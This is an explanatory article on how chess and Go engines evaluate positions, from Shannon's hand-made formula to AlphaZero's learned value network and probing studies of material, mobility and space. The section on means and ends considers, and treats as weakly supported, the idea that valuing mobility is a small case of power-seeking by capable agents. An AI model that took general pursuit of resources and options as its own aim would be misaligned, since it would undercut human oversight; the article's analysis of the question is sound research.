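# Learned evaluation of material, mobility and space in chess and Go engines

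## How chess and Go programs judge a position

A chess or Go engine is a program that chooses moves. Most engines combine search, which examines sequences of future moves, with evaluation, which gives a position a number for how good it is for one side. The rule or network that produces this number is the evaluation function. For decades, programmers wrote chess evaluation functions by hand, using quantities that human players already considered, such as the pieces a side has and the moves those pieces can make. The strongest engines now evaluate positions with neural networks, which learn from the results of games or searches.

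Researchers who examine these networks find internal signals that track traditional human measures such as material and mobility. In the clearest cases, nobody rewarded the network for having pieces or free moves, so the signals presumably exist because pieces and free moves help to win. Since material is a resource and mobility is a count of options, these findings have some bearing on instrumental convergence. Under this thesis, some theorists expect capable agents with very different goals to pursue the same means, above all resources and open options. Whether a chess network's valuation of material and mobility has anything in common with a general pursuit of power depends on what the learned numbers are, how training produces them and what happens to them when the game changes.

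### Why search needs an estimate

A chess player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that no legal move saves it. A program could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) shows why this is infeasible. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Storing the right move for every position in a table is also infeasible, since there are about 10⁴³ positions.

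The program therefore has to stop early and rely on an estimate. It looks a few moves ahead, applies the evaluation function to the positions where it stops, and works back from those numbers, assuming the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program. This procedure is called minimax search. The estimate at the end of each line stands in for all the moves the program did not examine.

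An exact evaluation function for chess would need only three values: won, drawn and lost. An approximate one has a more or less continuous range, which Shannon thought was appropriate because real players make mistakes, and a player who is a queen ahead wins far more easily than one who is a pawn ahead. The approximation can also mislead. If the program stops searching just after its queen captures a pawn, the position looks good even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Lai (2015) describes the standard remedy in *Giraffe*, a thesis on a self-taught chess engine. The program keeps searching captures until the position is quiet, and only then evaluates it.

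### Shannon's formula

Shannon gave an example of an evaluation function that later programmers elaborated for half a century:

score = 200·ΔK + 9·ΔQ + 5·ΔR + 3·(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5·(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1·ΔM + …

The sign Δ means White's number minus Black's, so ΔQ is +1 when White has one more queen than Black. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. These terms make up the material balance, measured in pawns. Each side always has exactly one king, so the king term is there to represent checkmate. Its weight of 200 exceeds anything the other terms can add up to, so no other advantage can make up for losing the king.

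D, S and I count three kinds of weak pawn, which are doubled, backward and isolated pawns respectively. Doubled pawns are two on the same file (column), a backward pawn has been left behind by its neighbours, and an isolated pawn has no friendly pawn on an adjacent file. M is mobility, which Shannon measured as the number of legal moves. He called the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates.

In one example endgame, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, while Black has a king on g8, a bishop on e7 and pawns on c5, f7, g7 and h6. (Letters mark columns and numbers mark rows.) No piece or pawn is under attack, so the formula applies.

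| Term | White | Black | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | +5.0 |
| Bishops and knights | 0 | 1 | −3.0 |
| Pawns | 3 | 4 | −1.0 |
| Weak pawns (Black's c5 is isolated) | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Legal moves | 20 | 15 | +0.5 |
| Total | | | +2.0 |

White is ahead by two pawns. Mobility accounts for a quarter of that lead, because White has 20 legal moves to Black's 15 and each extra move is worth only a tenth of a pawn. Mobility also overlaps with material, since the rook provides 12 of White's moves and the bishop 6 of Black's. This suggests that a piece's material value partly reflects how many moves it usually provides.

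Later engines refined how they counted mobility. The version of the engine Stockfish that Lai describes gave a piece no mobility credit for squares that an enemy piece of lesser value controlled. A queen can legally move to a square where a pawn will capture it, but the move is hardly useful. Stockfish also scored space, which Shannon's printed formula leaves out, by giving each side a bonus for safe empty squares in its own part of the board. A player whose pawns stand further forward has more room behind them to move pieces from one wing to the other.

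Shannon's appendix comes close to treating options as a separate quantity. Under the heading "Commitments, attacks and options", he listed pieces that must stay put to guard something and attacks that let a player choose whether to exchange.

Eliot Slater's *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) gave the first statistics on mobility, based on counts of legal moves in master games. In 78 decisive games, the eventual winners had more moves available than the losers, by a margin that grew as the game went on. In 380 games where neither side had won material by move 20, the average result rose almost linearly with the difference in mobility. Control of space, which Slater defined as squares in the opponent's half that a player can deny to the opponent, correlated with mobility at +0.83, and he regarded the two concepts as nearly identical.

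His figures show that mobility predicts results, though not very efficiently, as he said himself. Mobility may not cause those results, because a player who is winning for some other reason will also tend to have more moves.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. At the end, the player whose stones occupy and surround more of the board wins.

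No formula like Shannon's ever worked well for Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that nobody found successful hand-made rules, and programs had to learn from game records and later from playing against themselves.

### Learning the weights from results

Shannon had imagined a higher-level program that would vary the coefficients and keep those that won most often, but he did not think the methods then available were practical. A well-documented success came in 1999 with KnightCap, a chess program by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, three researchers in Canberra. As *TDLeaf(λ)* describes, they set every weight in its evaluation function to zero except the material weights, which they initially fixed at 1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen. The program could then calculate captures well enough but was, in the words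 of the paper *KnightCap*, "positionally completely ignorant". It played 25 games on an internet chess server and earned a rating of 1650 ± 50. The researchers then switched on learning, and after 308 games the rating was 2110 ± 50. (The companion paper gives 2150 for the same run.) On the usual rating formula, a player 460 points stronger than another scores about 93 points in 100 games.

The learning rule compares the program's successive judgements within a game. Write J(x) for the evaluation of position x. The temporal difference at move t is

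dₜ = J(xₜ₊₁) − J(xₜ),

and at the end of the game the actual result takes the place of the last evaluation. If the score drops from one move to the next, the earlier score was probably too high, and the rule lowers the weights of the features that produced it. Because the final comparison is with a real win, draw or loss, information about the result works its way back to earlier positions.

Baxter and colleagues changed the training method by adjusting the weights using the position at the end of the search's best line, since that position's features produced the score. They also ignored most sudden improvements that KnightCap had not predicted, so that it would not learn weights that relied on its opponents' blunders.

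KnightCap's rise from a rating of 1650 depended on its starting weights and its opponents. When every weight started at the value of one pawn, it climbed only from 1260 to about 1540 in more than a thousand games. A version that started with the normal material values but trained by playing itself lost a 100-game match to the internet-trained version by 89 to 11. Chess has no dice, so a deterministic program playing itself keeps producing much the same games.

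Programs can also learn material values. Baxter and colleagues cite work by Beal and Smith, whose program learned sensible piece values within 2,000 games of self-play with some random moves mixed in. But people still chose the features in all these programs. KnightCap could learn how much to penalize a doubled pawn only because people had already defined doubled pawns as a feature.

### The AlphaZero loop

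*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaZero. AlphaZero's network takes as input the placement of the pieces over the last eight positions, plus information such as castling rights and move counters, but no material total or mobility count. Its value head outputs v, the expected result of the game between −1 and +1, and its policy head outputs p, a probability for each legal move.

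Training starts from random weights and repeats one cycle. The program plays a game against itself, and before every move it runs a search of 800 simulations. Each simulation descends from the current position through the tree of possible moves, favouring moves that have few visits so far, a high probability from the policy head and a high average value. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that number enters the averages along the path. After 800 simulations, the share of visits each move received forms a distribution π, and the program picks its move in proportion to those shares. When the game ends, the rules supply the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

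l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

If the value head gives a position +0.3 and the player to move goes on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.3)² = 1.69, and training lowers v for similar positions. If the search spends 600 of its 800 simulations on one move, π for that move is 0.75, and the second term pulls the policy head's probability for it towards 0.75. The third term keeps the parameters small. The improved network guides the next searches, which produce better targets for further training. The chess version played 44 million games in nine hours.

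Training teaches the network to approximate the results of search. The policy head learns to give directly the move preferences that the search needed 800 simulations to reach. The value head learns to predict the average outcome of games in which both sides searched before each move. A single pass through the trained network then gives a judgement that reflects much past calculation without repeating it. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) calls this "amortized" planning, meaning that the program does the computation for planning in advance and reuses the results in later positions.

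*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out, in discussing AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo, that a value network estimates who will win if play continues under a given policy, not who would win with best play. A position that is winning only for a player who finds a very difficult sequence may therefore get a low value, and that value is correct for the players in the training games.

Much of these programs' playing strength also comes from search rather than from the network alone. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero rated 1777 with its policy head alone, 1992 with its value head alone and 2470 with a search of 400 simulations. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, built on the same design, rated 2418 with its value head alone and 2858 with search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) partly explains this gap. Visit counts record how often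 a search explored each move, which is only a noisy guide to the move most likely to win for a player that cannot search. Such a player also reaches positions that seldom arose in the training games, which were played with search.

### Means and ends

Philosophers call something finally valuable if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumentally valuable if it is worth having as a means to something else. In AlphaZero's training, the only candidate for final value is the game's result, z. The loss function has no term for queens, so if an extra queen raises the network's evaluation, v, it does so because players with an extra queen tended to win the training games.

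Designers deliberately reward the program only for the result of the game. If they also rewarded each capture, the program might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

Shannon's formula blurs the distinction between the goal of the game and the means of reaching it, because it counts the king, at 200, and the queen, at 9, in the same sum. A search that cannot reach the end of the game maximises this total, so mobility becomes part of its objective. Only the programmer who chose the queen's value saw the queen as a means to winning. In a learned evaluation, training sets the values by adjusting the weights when they fail to predict results. The queen's value therefore reflects how useful it is for winning, at least in the kinds of position that came up in training.

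Suppose, then, that a trained network contains a signal that rises with mobility. There are at least three ways to read it.

The most modest interpretation is that the signal is a predictive feature. Mobility correlates with winning in the training games, and the network uses this correlation without estimating what mobility does for the player who has it. Slater's tables would not support a stronger interpretation.

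A stronger claim is that the signal is a compiled valuation, meaning an estimate of how much the available moves contribute to winning. The network learned this estimate from past games or searches and now applies it without working out the consequences again. The estimate should depend on context, so ten free moves in front of an exposed enemy king ought to count for more than ten moves with nothing to attack. It may also be wrong in positions unlike those the network was trained on.

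The most ambitious reading treats the signal as a small instance of power-seeking. Options are useful for many purposes, so a capable agent would come to prefer them whatever its purpose, and a chess network that rates mobile positions highly would be one example. Slater suggested something similar in 1950, when he speculated that in many games, "from draughts to war", the advantage lies in creating a difference in mobility. The modern version has a formal measure, POWER, which is how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. The power-seeking reading needs more support than the other two, because a chess network has only ever had one goal, and evidence that it rates mobility highly as a means of winning at chess is not yet evidence about agents with other goals.

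### Four tests

Four questions help to separate these readings, and each needs a different kind of experiment.

Researchers usually look for a concept in a network by training a probe, a small model that tries to read the concept from the network's internal activations. A concept here is a function, chosen by the researchers, that assigns a number or a yes or no to each position. A probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing, because the information may already be in the input. Material, for example, is a weighted count of the pieces, which the input includes. Mobility is harder to compute because pieces block one another's paths, but Lai gave Giraffe the distance each rook, bishop and queen could travel in every direction, so finding those distances in Giraffe's activations would not show that it had learned to compute them. A fair test compares the probe with one trained on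 the raw input.

A network can encode a quantity, such as material or mobility, without using it. Researchers test whether the quantity affects the output with a causal intervention, in which they change the internal activations that encode it and see whether the evaluation or the chosen move also changes. Without this test, even the claim that the network uses the quantity as a predictive feature is unproven, since the signal might be a by-product of some other computation.

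If a queen is only a means to an end, its learned value should change with the rules and the goal. It should fall when the rules weaken the queen and turn negative in a game where the player who gets rid of every piece wins. Under the power-seeking reading, networks trained separately for many different goals should also mostly learn to assign value to mobility, even where the goal gives no obvious reason to. Testing this requires more than a single network trained on ordinary chess.

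A large advantage in material and mobility does not always mean a winning position. In chess, the game is a draw by stalemate if the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. This happens with a black king on h8, a white queen on g6, a white king on a1 and Black to move. White is a queen ahead and has 26 moves to Black's none, so Shannon's formula gives White an enormous advantage of 9 + 2.6 = 11.6. A one-line check for legal moves fixes this case. Positions where a player must give up material or safety now for a win several moves away are harder. A network that makes the sacrifice is treating material as a means to winning. A network that refuses may have a preference for keeping what it has, or it may only be applying an estimate that was right in most of its training games. Researchers have to examine the network's computation as well as its move to distinguish these two explanations.

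## AlphaZero: probing a chess network for material, mobility and space

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game or a handwritten piece value, so any human chess concepts in its network can only have come from the rules and its own play. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched for such concepts at every stage of the network's training. They found that simple probes could recover many human concepts from the trained network, at least in part, and that material began to count heavily in its evaluation before mobility did. A 2021 preprint with the same title gives some further results and differs from the journal article on when space began to count.

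### The network, the concepts and the positions

The team trained AlphaZero for a million steps, slightly longer than Silver and colleagues had, and saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, at many points in training. Each step used 4,096 of the latest million self-play positions. Every 1,000 steps, the newest network replaced the one generating the games.

The main body of the network is a chain of 20 blocks, which the researchers count as layers. The output of each block consists of 16,384 numbers, or 256 for each of the 64 squares. These numbers are the network's activations. Each block adds its own result to what it receives:

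z₍d+1₎ = z₍d₎ + f₍d₎(z₍d₎)

Here z₀ is the input, z₍d₎ is the activations at depth d, and f₍d₎ is the function the block computes. The value and policy heads both take z₂₀ as input. Each block adds to a running total, so a quantity computed in an early block remains available unless a later block alters it.

Most of the important concepts came from Stockfish 8, a version of the engine with a handwritten evaluation function. The function has separate parts for material, mobility, space, king safety, threats and imbalance. Imbalance adjusts the piece count for combinations such as a pair of bishops. The researchers added 116 of their own, many of them yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen.

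The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive, with duplicates removed. Each probe for a numerical concept used 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for tuning and 30,000 for testing. For yes-or-no concepts, the positions were balanced between the two answers, which left fewer training positions for rare concepts, but never fewer than 50,363.

### Reading a number from the activations

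A linear probe predicts a concept by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. If c is Stockfish's mobility score for a position, the probe's prediction is

ĉ = w·z₍d₎ + b

and training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

average of (ĉ − c)² + λ·Σ|wᵢ|

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises large weights. The probe has 16,384 weights and was trained on 100,000 positions, about six per weight, so without the second term it could fit chance patterns in the data. That penalty pushes most weights to zero, which makes the probe "sparse". The researchers chose the penalty's strength, λ, by testing different values on held-out data. They left the network unchanged.

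The AlphaZero study used a linear probe because a more flexible one might compute the concept itself. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes this as a standing concern about large probes, since a high score may reflect the probe's own learning. A linear probe cannot trace a bishop's path to the first piece blocking it, so if the probe predicts mobility accurately, the network has probably already done most of the computation.

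For numerical concepts, the score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept and the sums run over the test positions. A probe that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At 0.75, the squared errors are a quarter of what guessing the average would produce, so the typical error is half the concept's standard deviation. If Stockfish's scores had a standard deviation of two pawns, for example, such a probe would typically be off by about one pawn. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that 50% counts as 0, which turns an accuracy of 95% into a score of 0.9.

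"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" trains a separate probe for each concept at each layer of each checkpoint. The resulting charts show which concepts the network represents, when in training each one appears, and in which layers.

For comparison, the researchers trained probes on the raw input and on the untrained network. The untrained network has random weights, so its scores show how much of a probe's score can come from just mixing the input into thousands of new numbers. Probes trained to predict random targets scored zero in every case.

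A rising score means that the network makes more information about the concept accessible to a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. Training can change how accessible this information is, but the network adds no information about the position, since the input already contains all of it. McGrath and colleagues connect r² to a formal measure of this accessibility, called predictive V-information, which counts only the information that a given class of probes can use.

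### Where and when the concepts appear

For many concepts, probes do poorly on the raw input and on the untrained network, and scores often stay low until around 32,000 training steps. After that point in training, scores rise quickly over the first layers and usually level off by about the tenth. In the preprint, the probe for Stockfish's total score has an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. Scores for some concepts keep rising in later layers. The score for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move rises throughout the network, which suggests that the later layers compute some consequences of possible moves.

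The comparison with the input matters for material because, according to the preprint, probes can read piece counts trivially from the input, whereas the difference in material becomes readable only with training. This is odd, since a fixed weighted difference of piece counts is just a sum over the input. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which applied the same concepts to Leela Chess Zero, points out that Stockfish changes the value of each piece with the phase of the game. This may partly explain the result, because a linear probe on the input cannot make that adjustment, but the adjustment seems too small to account for the whole effect.

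As AlphaZero gets stronger, the correlation between its activations and Stockfish's threats score first rises and then falls. Imbalance is readable in the early layers but not in the last one. Since each block adds to the activations it receives, later blocks must have altered this information or mixed it with something else. The network may have used it to compute something more useful, or its representation of threats may have come to differ from Stockfish's. A linear probe cannot distinguish these possibilities. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that human concepts also became less readable with depth in another chess network, under three kinds of probe, one of them non-linear. The limits of linear probes are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation in that network.

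McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score, at the tenth layer of the fully trained network, was furthest from the true value. In 12 of these positions the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function counts the queen as still on the board, because Stockfish's search will play out the exchange before it uses the score. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so the researchers hypothesise that its network takes the coming capture into account. If they are right, the network's evaluation of material already includes a little calculation about which pieces will survive.

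The researchers also looked for patterns without defining them in advance, by breaking the activations down into a small number of recurring components. According to the summary of this work in Press and Golubev's *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), one component tracked which squares the opponent's pieces can reach. This is close to the information needed to count mobility. Most components in the later layers remain unexplained.

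AlphaZero's network is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments directly. Instead, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, probed 12 checkpoints of a Leela network with the same 20-block design. They describe a "striking similarity" to the original results. The first concept their network represented strongly was whether the player to move was in check, followed soon afterwards by whether either queen was under threat. They also probed for random labels to check the method. Their list of concepts includes material advantage but not mobility or space, so independent support for the findings on those two is weaker.

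### From the concepts to the evaluation

A readable concept might play no part in the network's judgement, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore ran a second experiment, in which they tried to predict the value head's output, v, from human concepts alone:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values for the position, and w contains one weight for each concept. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1, so a large advantage counts less than proportionally, as it should when the game is nearly won. If a pawn had a weight of 0.2, the predicted result would be about +0.20 for a one-pawn lead and about +0.95 for a nine-pawn lead.

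In the simplest version, the list held only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. This is the material part of Shannon's formula, except that the weights come from the network's evaluations. The team used positions where at least one difference was not zero and divided each weight by the weight of a pawn. By 128,000 training steps, the weights had come close to chess players' conventional values.

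AlphaZero was not given a table of piece values, so the regression is good evidence that something like the conventional values emerges from learning to predict who will win. It does not show that the network stores a value for each piece, because the regression weights are averages over many positions. A network that evaluated each rook by its surroundings could produce the same average.

For the broader concepts, the team used six Stockfish scores: material, mobility, space, king safety, threats and imbalance. They divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. The preprint and the journal article both report that material mattered early and that mobility, king safety and threats gained importance from about 32,000 training steps, but their accounts of space differ.

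| Concept | 2021 preprint | McGrath and colleagues, 2022 article |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Gains weight from about 16,000 steps | Differs from zero at 2,000 steps |
| Mobility, king safety, threats | Gain weight from about 32,000 steps | Differ from zero only after 8,000 steps and rise substantially from 32,000 |
| Space | Gains weight late, and little of it | Differs from zero at 2,000 steps |

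The article's figures combine three training runs from different random starting points, and a weight "differs from zero" when its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. A very small weight can pass this test if the runs agree, so the two accounts of space are compatible if space had a small but consistent weight from early on. But the article's results give little support to the idea that the network learns material first and space last. The order of material and mobility is better supported, since both versions report it.

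Imbalance had a small weight at 32,000 steps, but the weight soon fell back to about zero. This matches the probe results, in which imbalance could not be recovered from the last layer. Because the two experiments use different methods, their agreement is some evidence that the fully trained network does not use Stockfish's version of the concept.

### How the checkpoints played

Kramnik assessed the checkpoints from their games before seeing the other results. The team ran 100 games between each pair of consecutive checkpoints, taken at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps.

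The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version. Kramnik thought the 16,000-step version evaluated material only crudely. It misjudged complex positions, entered bad exchanges and lost because it fell behind in pieces. The 32,000-step version seemed to evaluate material soundly and took advantage of these mistakes.

The 32,000-step version then lost to the 64,000-step version, which won 79 games, drew 20 and lost one. Kramnik thought the two versions differed most in how they handled king safety when each side had a different kind of advantage. The 32,000-step version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term material sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. He also found the 64,000-step version somewhat better at everything.

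The 128,000-step version was better at judging which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended well, kept the extra material and won. The article reports that it had 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses against the 64,000-step version, but these results add up to only 80 of the 100 games.

These assessments fit the regression. Material was the obvious difference between the earliest pair, and attack and defence separated the later ones. Kramnik also describes players that increasingly judge when material is worth giving up and when it is worth taking, which one weight per concept cannot show. However, this is the reading of one expert, who was also a co-author of the paper. The checkpoints also differ in every aspect of their play, so comparing their games cannot isolate the effect of any one concept.

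AlphaZero's openings changed over much the same period. White has 20 legal first moves, and for about 25,000 training steps the policy head gave them roughly equal probabilities. It then quickly began to favour the two standard central pawn advances, and by about 60,000 steps it also favoured other popular openings. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network could recognise good openings once it had learned the relevant concepts, especially material and mobility. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish that learning the concepts caused the change in openings.

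Separate training runs sometimes produced different opening preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two runs gave one of them, the Berlin defence, a probability of around 90%, while two others gave it less than 8% and favoured the other reply. Piece values settled near the conventional ones when the team averaged over three runs. This would be expected if the rules of chess largely determine how much a rook contributes to winning, while chance determines which of two equally good openings a run favours.

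### What the probes can establish

McGrath and colleagues say their methods show correlation, not causation. They chose not to use causal methods for studying concepts because they would have had to assume a causal structure that might misrepresent the network. In response to the usual worry about probes, they argue that the comparisons with the input and the untrained network tie any change in score to a change in the network's activations.

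That reply does establish that training changed something relevant, since the same probe, trained on the same positions, does better on the trained network than on the random one. Studies without such a comparison can easily mislead. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined language models before and after reinforcement learning. Its linear probes for "strategic situation" scored 0.686 on the original model and 0.684 on the final one, where 0.5 is chance. Someone who had probed only the final model might have credited reinforcement learning with a signal that was already there.

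The control with random targets is less informative than it looks. Most work on such controls comes from research on language models, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's shortcomings there. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed giving each distinct word a fixed random label. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them, and because the words recur in the test data, memorising them raises its test accuracy. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents this as the standard safeguard and warns that a probe with low selectivity may have exploited spurious features.

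The researchers removed duplicate positions from the chess data. If every position received its own random target, nothing a probe memorised in training could help it on the test positions, so even a very flexible probe would score about zero. This control can reveal a leak between the training and test data, but it cannot measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the network's representations. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's test would assign a random value to something that recurs across games, such as a pawn structure.

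*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions their test. In its experiments, a probe reached 74.48% on a random-label task, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on the real one. By the selectivity measure, this was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. According to the paper, accuracy on random labels may not come from the probe alone, because a model that represents each word's identity already provides much of what is needed to memorise the labels.

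A more serious problem is that mobility overlaps with material, so a probe could predict mobility fairly well from material alone. None of the comparisons in the AlphaZero study separates the two. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar difficulty. Its probes predicted whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's chain of reasoning would work, which depended partly on the state's place in the chain. One of its controls therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same place. For chess, researchers could shuffle mobility scores among positions with the same material balance. A probe trained on the shuffled scores could still use material, so if the real probe did better, the improvement would have to come from something other than material.

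Overlap also affects the regression on the value head. Slater's correlation of +0.83 between mobility and control of space gives an idea of the scale, although he defined space differently from Stockfish. In an ordinary regression with two predictors, a correlation that high makes the uncertainty about each weight about 1.8 times as large as it would be if the predictors were unrelated. If the network's evaluation depended on mobility but not on space, space would still predict the evaluation quite well by itself, because players with more space tend to have more moves, but its weight would be near zero once mobility was in the formula. A low weight for space therefore means only that space adds little to the other five concepts, and the network may still tend to give higher evaluations to positions with more space.

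The choice of positions also affects the results, because the probes and regressions used human games while the network trained on its own. In human games, certain advantages tend to occur together because competent players create them together, and a probe can rely on these patterns. The mismatch is greatest at the early checkpoints. At 2,000 steps, the network had trained mostly on games with nearly random moves, which were unlike human games. Some of the later rise in scores could come from the network's own games becoming more like human ones. Repeating the analysis on self-play positions would help to settle this.

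A regression weight describes how an output varies, not how the network computes it. For example, the value head might respond to weak squares around the enemy king. If Stockfish's king safety score captured those squares poorly and active pieces tended to attack them, the regression would assign weight to mobility. Only a causal intervention could show whether a mobility signal affects the evaluation. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes such interventions on Leela's network, but uses them to study how it looks ahead. The AlphaZero study is also limited by its fixed list of human concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), by some of the same researchers, tried to overcome this limit by extracting new concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to four grandmasters.

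### Why material came before mobility

If the network's signals are compiled valuations of what helps to win, the order makes sense. The value head learns to predict the results of games between the players who generated the training data, and early in training those players were very weak. Such players lose because they give pieces away in bad exchanges, and a few extra legal moves seldom save the game. Once both sides can keep their pieces, more games depend on how well the pieces work together and how safe the kings are. Mobility then becomes worth more because the players can use it.

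Kramnik's comments support this account, as does the rise in the weight of mobility after the network had learned about material. On this view, the network was tracking the value of mobility, which was small for the player at 16,000 training steps and considerably larger for the player at 128,000.

However, a network that had merely picked up whatever correlates with winning would learn in the same order. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a program predicts the result z from a single feature x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, by the rule v = w·x. Training reduces the average of (z − w·x)². When w is zero, the slope of this error is

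−2 × average of (z·x)

so the weight at first grows at a rate proportional to the correlation between the feature and the result. If material had a correlation of 0.6 with the result and mobility 0.2, the weight of material would start out growing three times as fast. The program needs no estimate of what either feature contributes to a win.

AlphaZero's network is far more complicated than this, but that also favours material, because the network has to compute a feature before it can use it, and material is easier to compute than mobility.

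Press and Golubev found some evidence that material is the stronger predictor. They had language models write simple yes-or-no rules and tested them on 200,000 positions from strong players' games. Stockfish judged half of the positions clearly better for the player to move and half clearly worse. A rule that checks whether the player to move is ahead in material was true of 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. The gap was 10.3 points for a rule about pawns that gain space in the centre, and 5.3 points for a rule that checks for a clear advantage in mobility, space, development or active rooks.

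These figures exaggerate the difference, because the rule about space covers only players who are not behind in material and the rule about mobility excludes players who are a pawn or more ahead. A rule that combined mobility, space and several other positional features, also only for players who were not behind in material, had a gap of 34.8 points. The positions also came from much better players than AlphaZero was early in its training. Even so, a learner that learned the strongest single predictor first would start with material.

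The order of learning therefore doesn't show whether the network learned a compiled valuation or a predictive feature. It provides even less support for the idea that the network generally prefers to keep its options open, because mobility became important late, when it had become more useful for winning.

The two explanations make different predictions when a player has many moves of little use. A crude predictive feature would still count those moves in full. The AlphaZero regression cannot detect the difference because it gives mobility the same weight in every position. Researchers could fit separate weights for positions where the extra moves lead towards the enemy king and positions where they achieve little. A large difference between the weights would be evidence against the crude feature, but ruling out a more refined correlation would still require a causal intervention or a change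 of rules.

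## Piece values when the rules or the goal change

Researchers can use chess variants to test whether a queen's value depends on the rules and the goal of the game. Many variants keep the board and pieces but change a rule or two. In antichess, players try to lose all their pieces. Researchers need to interpret the results with care, because a value they estimate from finished games may not exist inside the program that played them.

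### How far the number of moves explains a piece's value

Chess writers have known since the nineteenth century how many squares each piece can reach on average on an empty board, and Pav (2025) gives the figures in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) estimated piece values from AlphaZero's games against itself.

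| Piece | Average moves, empty board | Value in pawns | Value per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 5.25 | 3.05 | 0.58 |
| Bishop | 8.75 | 3.33 | 0.38 |
| Rook | 14 | 5.63 | 0.40 |
| Queen | 22.75 | 9.50 | 0.42 |

The values of the bishop, rook and queen are nearly proportional to the number of moves each can make, at about 0.4 pawns per move. At that rate a knight would be worth 2.1 pawns, almost a pawn less than its actual value.

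The likely reason is that other pieces get in the way. Bishops, rooks and queens slide along lines and have to stop at the first piece they meet, whereas a knight jumps. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each square is empty with probability q. A rook can reach a square k steps away only if the k − 1 squares in between are empty, which has probability qᵏ⁻¹. In each of its four directions, there is room for k steps from a fraction (8 − k)/8 of the squares on the board. The rook therefore reaches, on average,

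4 · Σ ((8 − k)/8) · qᵏ⁻¹ squares, summing over k from 1 to 7.

For a bishop the fraction is squared, because a diagonal step needs room along both the row and the column. On an empty board (q = 1), the formulas give the familiar 14 moves for the rook and 8.75 for the bishop. With a quarter of the squares occupied, as when half the pieces are gone, they give 8.8 for the rook and 6.3 for the bishop, and therefore 15.1 for the queen. The knight's count stays at 5.25. A friendly piece on the target square also rules out a move, but this reduces every piece's count in the same proportion. Value per move then ranges from 0.53 for the bishop to 0.64 for the rook, with the knight at 0.58, so most of the anomaly disappears.

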